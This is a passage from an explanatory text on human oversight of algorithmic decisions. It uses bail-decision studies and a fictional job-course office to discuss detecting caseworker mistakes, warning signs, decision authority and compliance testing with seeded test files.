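Two assumptions make mistakes detectable. One is that certain facts, such as a defendant's record of missed court dates, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds it. The other is a limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released, which Rambachan derives from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, those with a bad record whom a judge released missed court 40% of the time, while those with a clean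 record whom the judge detained would have done so at most 30% of the time. Under these assumptions, no preference or private information can justify releasing the first group and detaining the second. Rambachan found such mistakes for at least 20% of the New York City judges studied, using data from 2008 to 2013. The other judges may also have made mistakes that the test can't detect.

More than one description can fit a person's decisions well. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they collected all the small decision trees, or short sequences of yes-or-no questions, that reproduced the decisions about equally well. One magistrate had 1,188 such trees and another had 40. The weights in the Vienna group's housing experiment were ambiguous in the same way.

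Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of that magistrate's trees. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the data lacked. An analyst could also start with the decisions that no simple rule explains. Some will involve errors, but others will reflect the private information that caseworkers are there to supply. An office that pressed caseworkers to follow the rules inferred from their own decisions would lose that information.

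With these cases set aside, a small decision tree matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But magistrates refused a personal bond, which releases a defendant without payment, in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would do nearly as well overall. More worryingly, similar cases had the same outcome about 76% of the time before the same magistrate but only about 55% before different ones.

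An inferred rule is therefore a good reason to talk to a caseworker, but not to discipline one. The director could show the caseworker a few pairs of similar applicants whom they treated differently and ask why.

### Warning signs

Some problems are visible without a statistical test, although each sign can have several causes.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | A good algorithm, too little time, fear of blame, or an override button that is hard to find | Add test cases with wrong recommendations and see whether caseworkers notice |
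| The same reason copied many times | A common situation without a rule, a form that rewards speed, or a cover for a forbidden ground | Ask for the fact behind the reason in ten of the cases |
| Large differences between caseworkers | Different applicants, different cut-offs, or different skill at interviews | Give the same 20 files to several caseworkers |
| Many successful appeals | Missing facts, an unclear instruction, or a faulty score | Find out whether the caseworker could have known what the applicant said on appeal |

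If caseworkers almost never override, Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring and intervention helps to find the cause. Overseers must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it effectively. Suppose caseworkers follow the recommendation in test cases where the score ignores a foreign diploma. If they miss the diploma because the scan is three screens away from the recommendation, the office should change the screen. If they see the diploma but don't realise that the score ignores it, they need training. If they realise this but follow the recommendation because a supervisor counts their finished cases, neither a new screen nor training will help.

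The remedy for disagreement between caseworkers also depends on its cause. If several of them read the same 20 files and agree on the facts but not on who should get a course, they are using different cut-offs, and a clearer instruction can make their decisions more consistent. If they disagree on the facts, a stricter rule could make decisions worse, because it would also bind the caseworkers who judge applicants well. The weaker interviewers need practice or help from a colleague.

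Appeals provide valuable information, but the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 people who get no course in a month appeal, and 30 succeed. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 50% success rate can't be applied to all refusals. Many applicants also don't know that they can appeal, so more than 30 refusals may be wrong. If ten of the 30 succeeded because of an unrecorded diploma, the analyst should search the files of the 5,940 people who didn't appeal for the same problem.

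### Who may change what

The analyst can find a problem and propose a remedy, but shouldn't decide which remedy to adopt. In the example of the 45 withdrawals, the director changes the instruction on "unlikely to finish" after hearing from the caseworkers. The designers correct the records of certificates and calculate how the correction would change recommendations in each group. If the effect is large, the director approves the correction before it goes live.

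The director, or whoever set the aims by statute, has authority over them. She may decide that a gap of four points is acceptable, but she should say so openly, give a reason and record the date. Otherwise the office could hide any drift by quietly redefining its aims to fit the latest figures. Caseworkers can argue for new aims, and their overrides may be the best evidence for the change.

The office should also avoid changing the instruction and the algorithm in the same month, because then it couldn't tell which change had worked. It could first try a new instruction on a random half of the caseworkers. It shouldn't delay urgent corrections to unlawful or dangerous decisions for a trial.

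In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar where the template began, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues call for continuous updating as new problems arise. They also propose measuring the system's performance with and without oversight, and how long overseers take to resolve a problem. The office can calculate resolution times from its log if designers record when they received and corrected each fault. Comparing performance with and without oversight is harder, because the office doesn't know how the people it refused would have done on a course.

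### Testing compliance

An outside auditor could check the office's oversight with a checklist or an experiment, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes as the two ends of a range. A checklist takes little effort and might cover whether a stop button exists and whether overseers have been trained on their tendency to trust the system too much. But an office could pass every item even if its caseworkers never notice a mistake. An experiment measures whether caseworkers notice mistakes, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another office.

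The fictional office could put 200 test files into the normal queues, ten for each caseworker, with wrong recommendations in half of them. At 4.8 minutes a file, reviewing them would take 16 hours in total. Caseworkers should know that test files exist, but not which ones. Suppose they override 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 15 of the 100 right ones. The auditor needs both figures, because caseworkers who overrode every recommendation would catch all 100 mistakes.

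The director has to decide before the test what result is good enough. The paper warns that, in hindsight, an organisation could defend any form of oversight as the best possible. If she wrote down a target of 70, a result of 60 means the office has failed and has to change something. Without a target, she could easily argue that 60 is respectable for people in such a hurry.

Test files work only where somebody knows the right answer. Fairness may have no agreed answer, because it has several definitions and an office can't satisfy them all at once. The director chose equal course rates, but an auditor who preferred equal error rates could fail the office even though it had done what the director wanted. The director and auditor should therefore agree on a definition before the audit.

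The paper suggests combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the office with perfect paperwork and inattentive caseworkers, because its checklist result looks clear. It would be better to decide when to add an experiment based on how much harm an undetected mistake could do. The paper is a position paper and reports no trial of either method. It does not say how often to repeat a test, though it mentions software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. For the fictional office, a small test every six months and after each major update would take each caseworker less than an hour per test.
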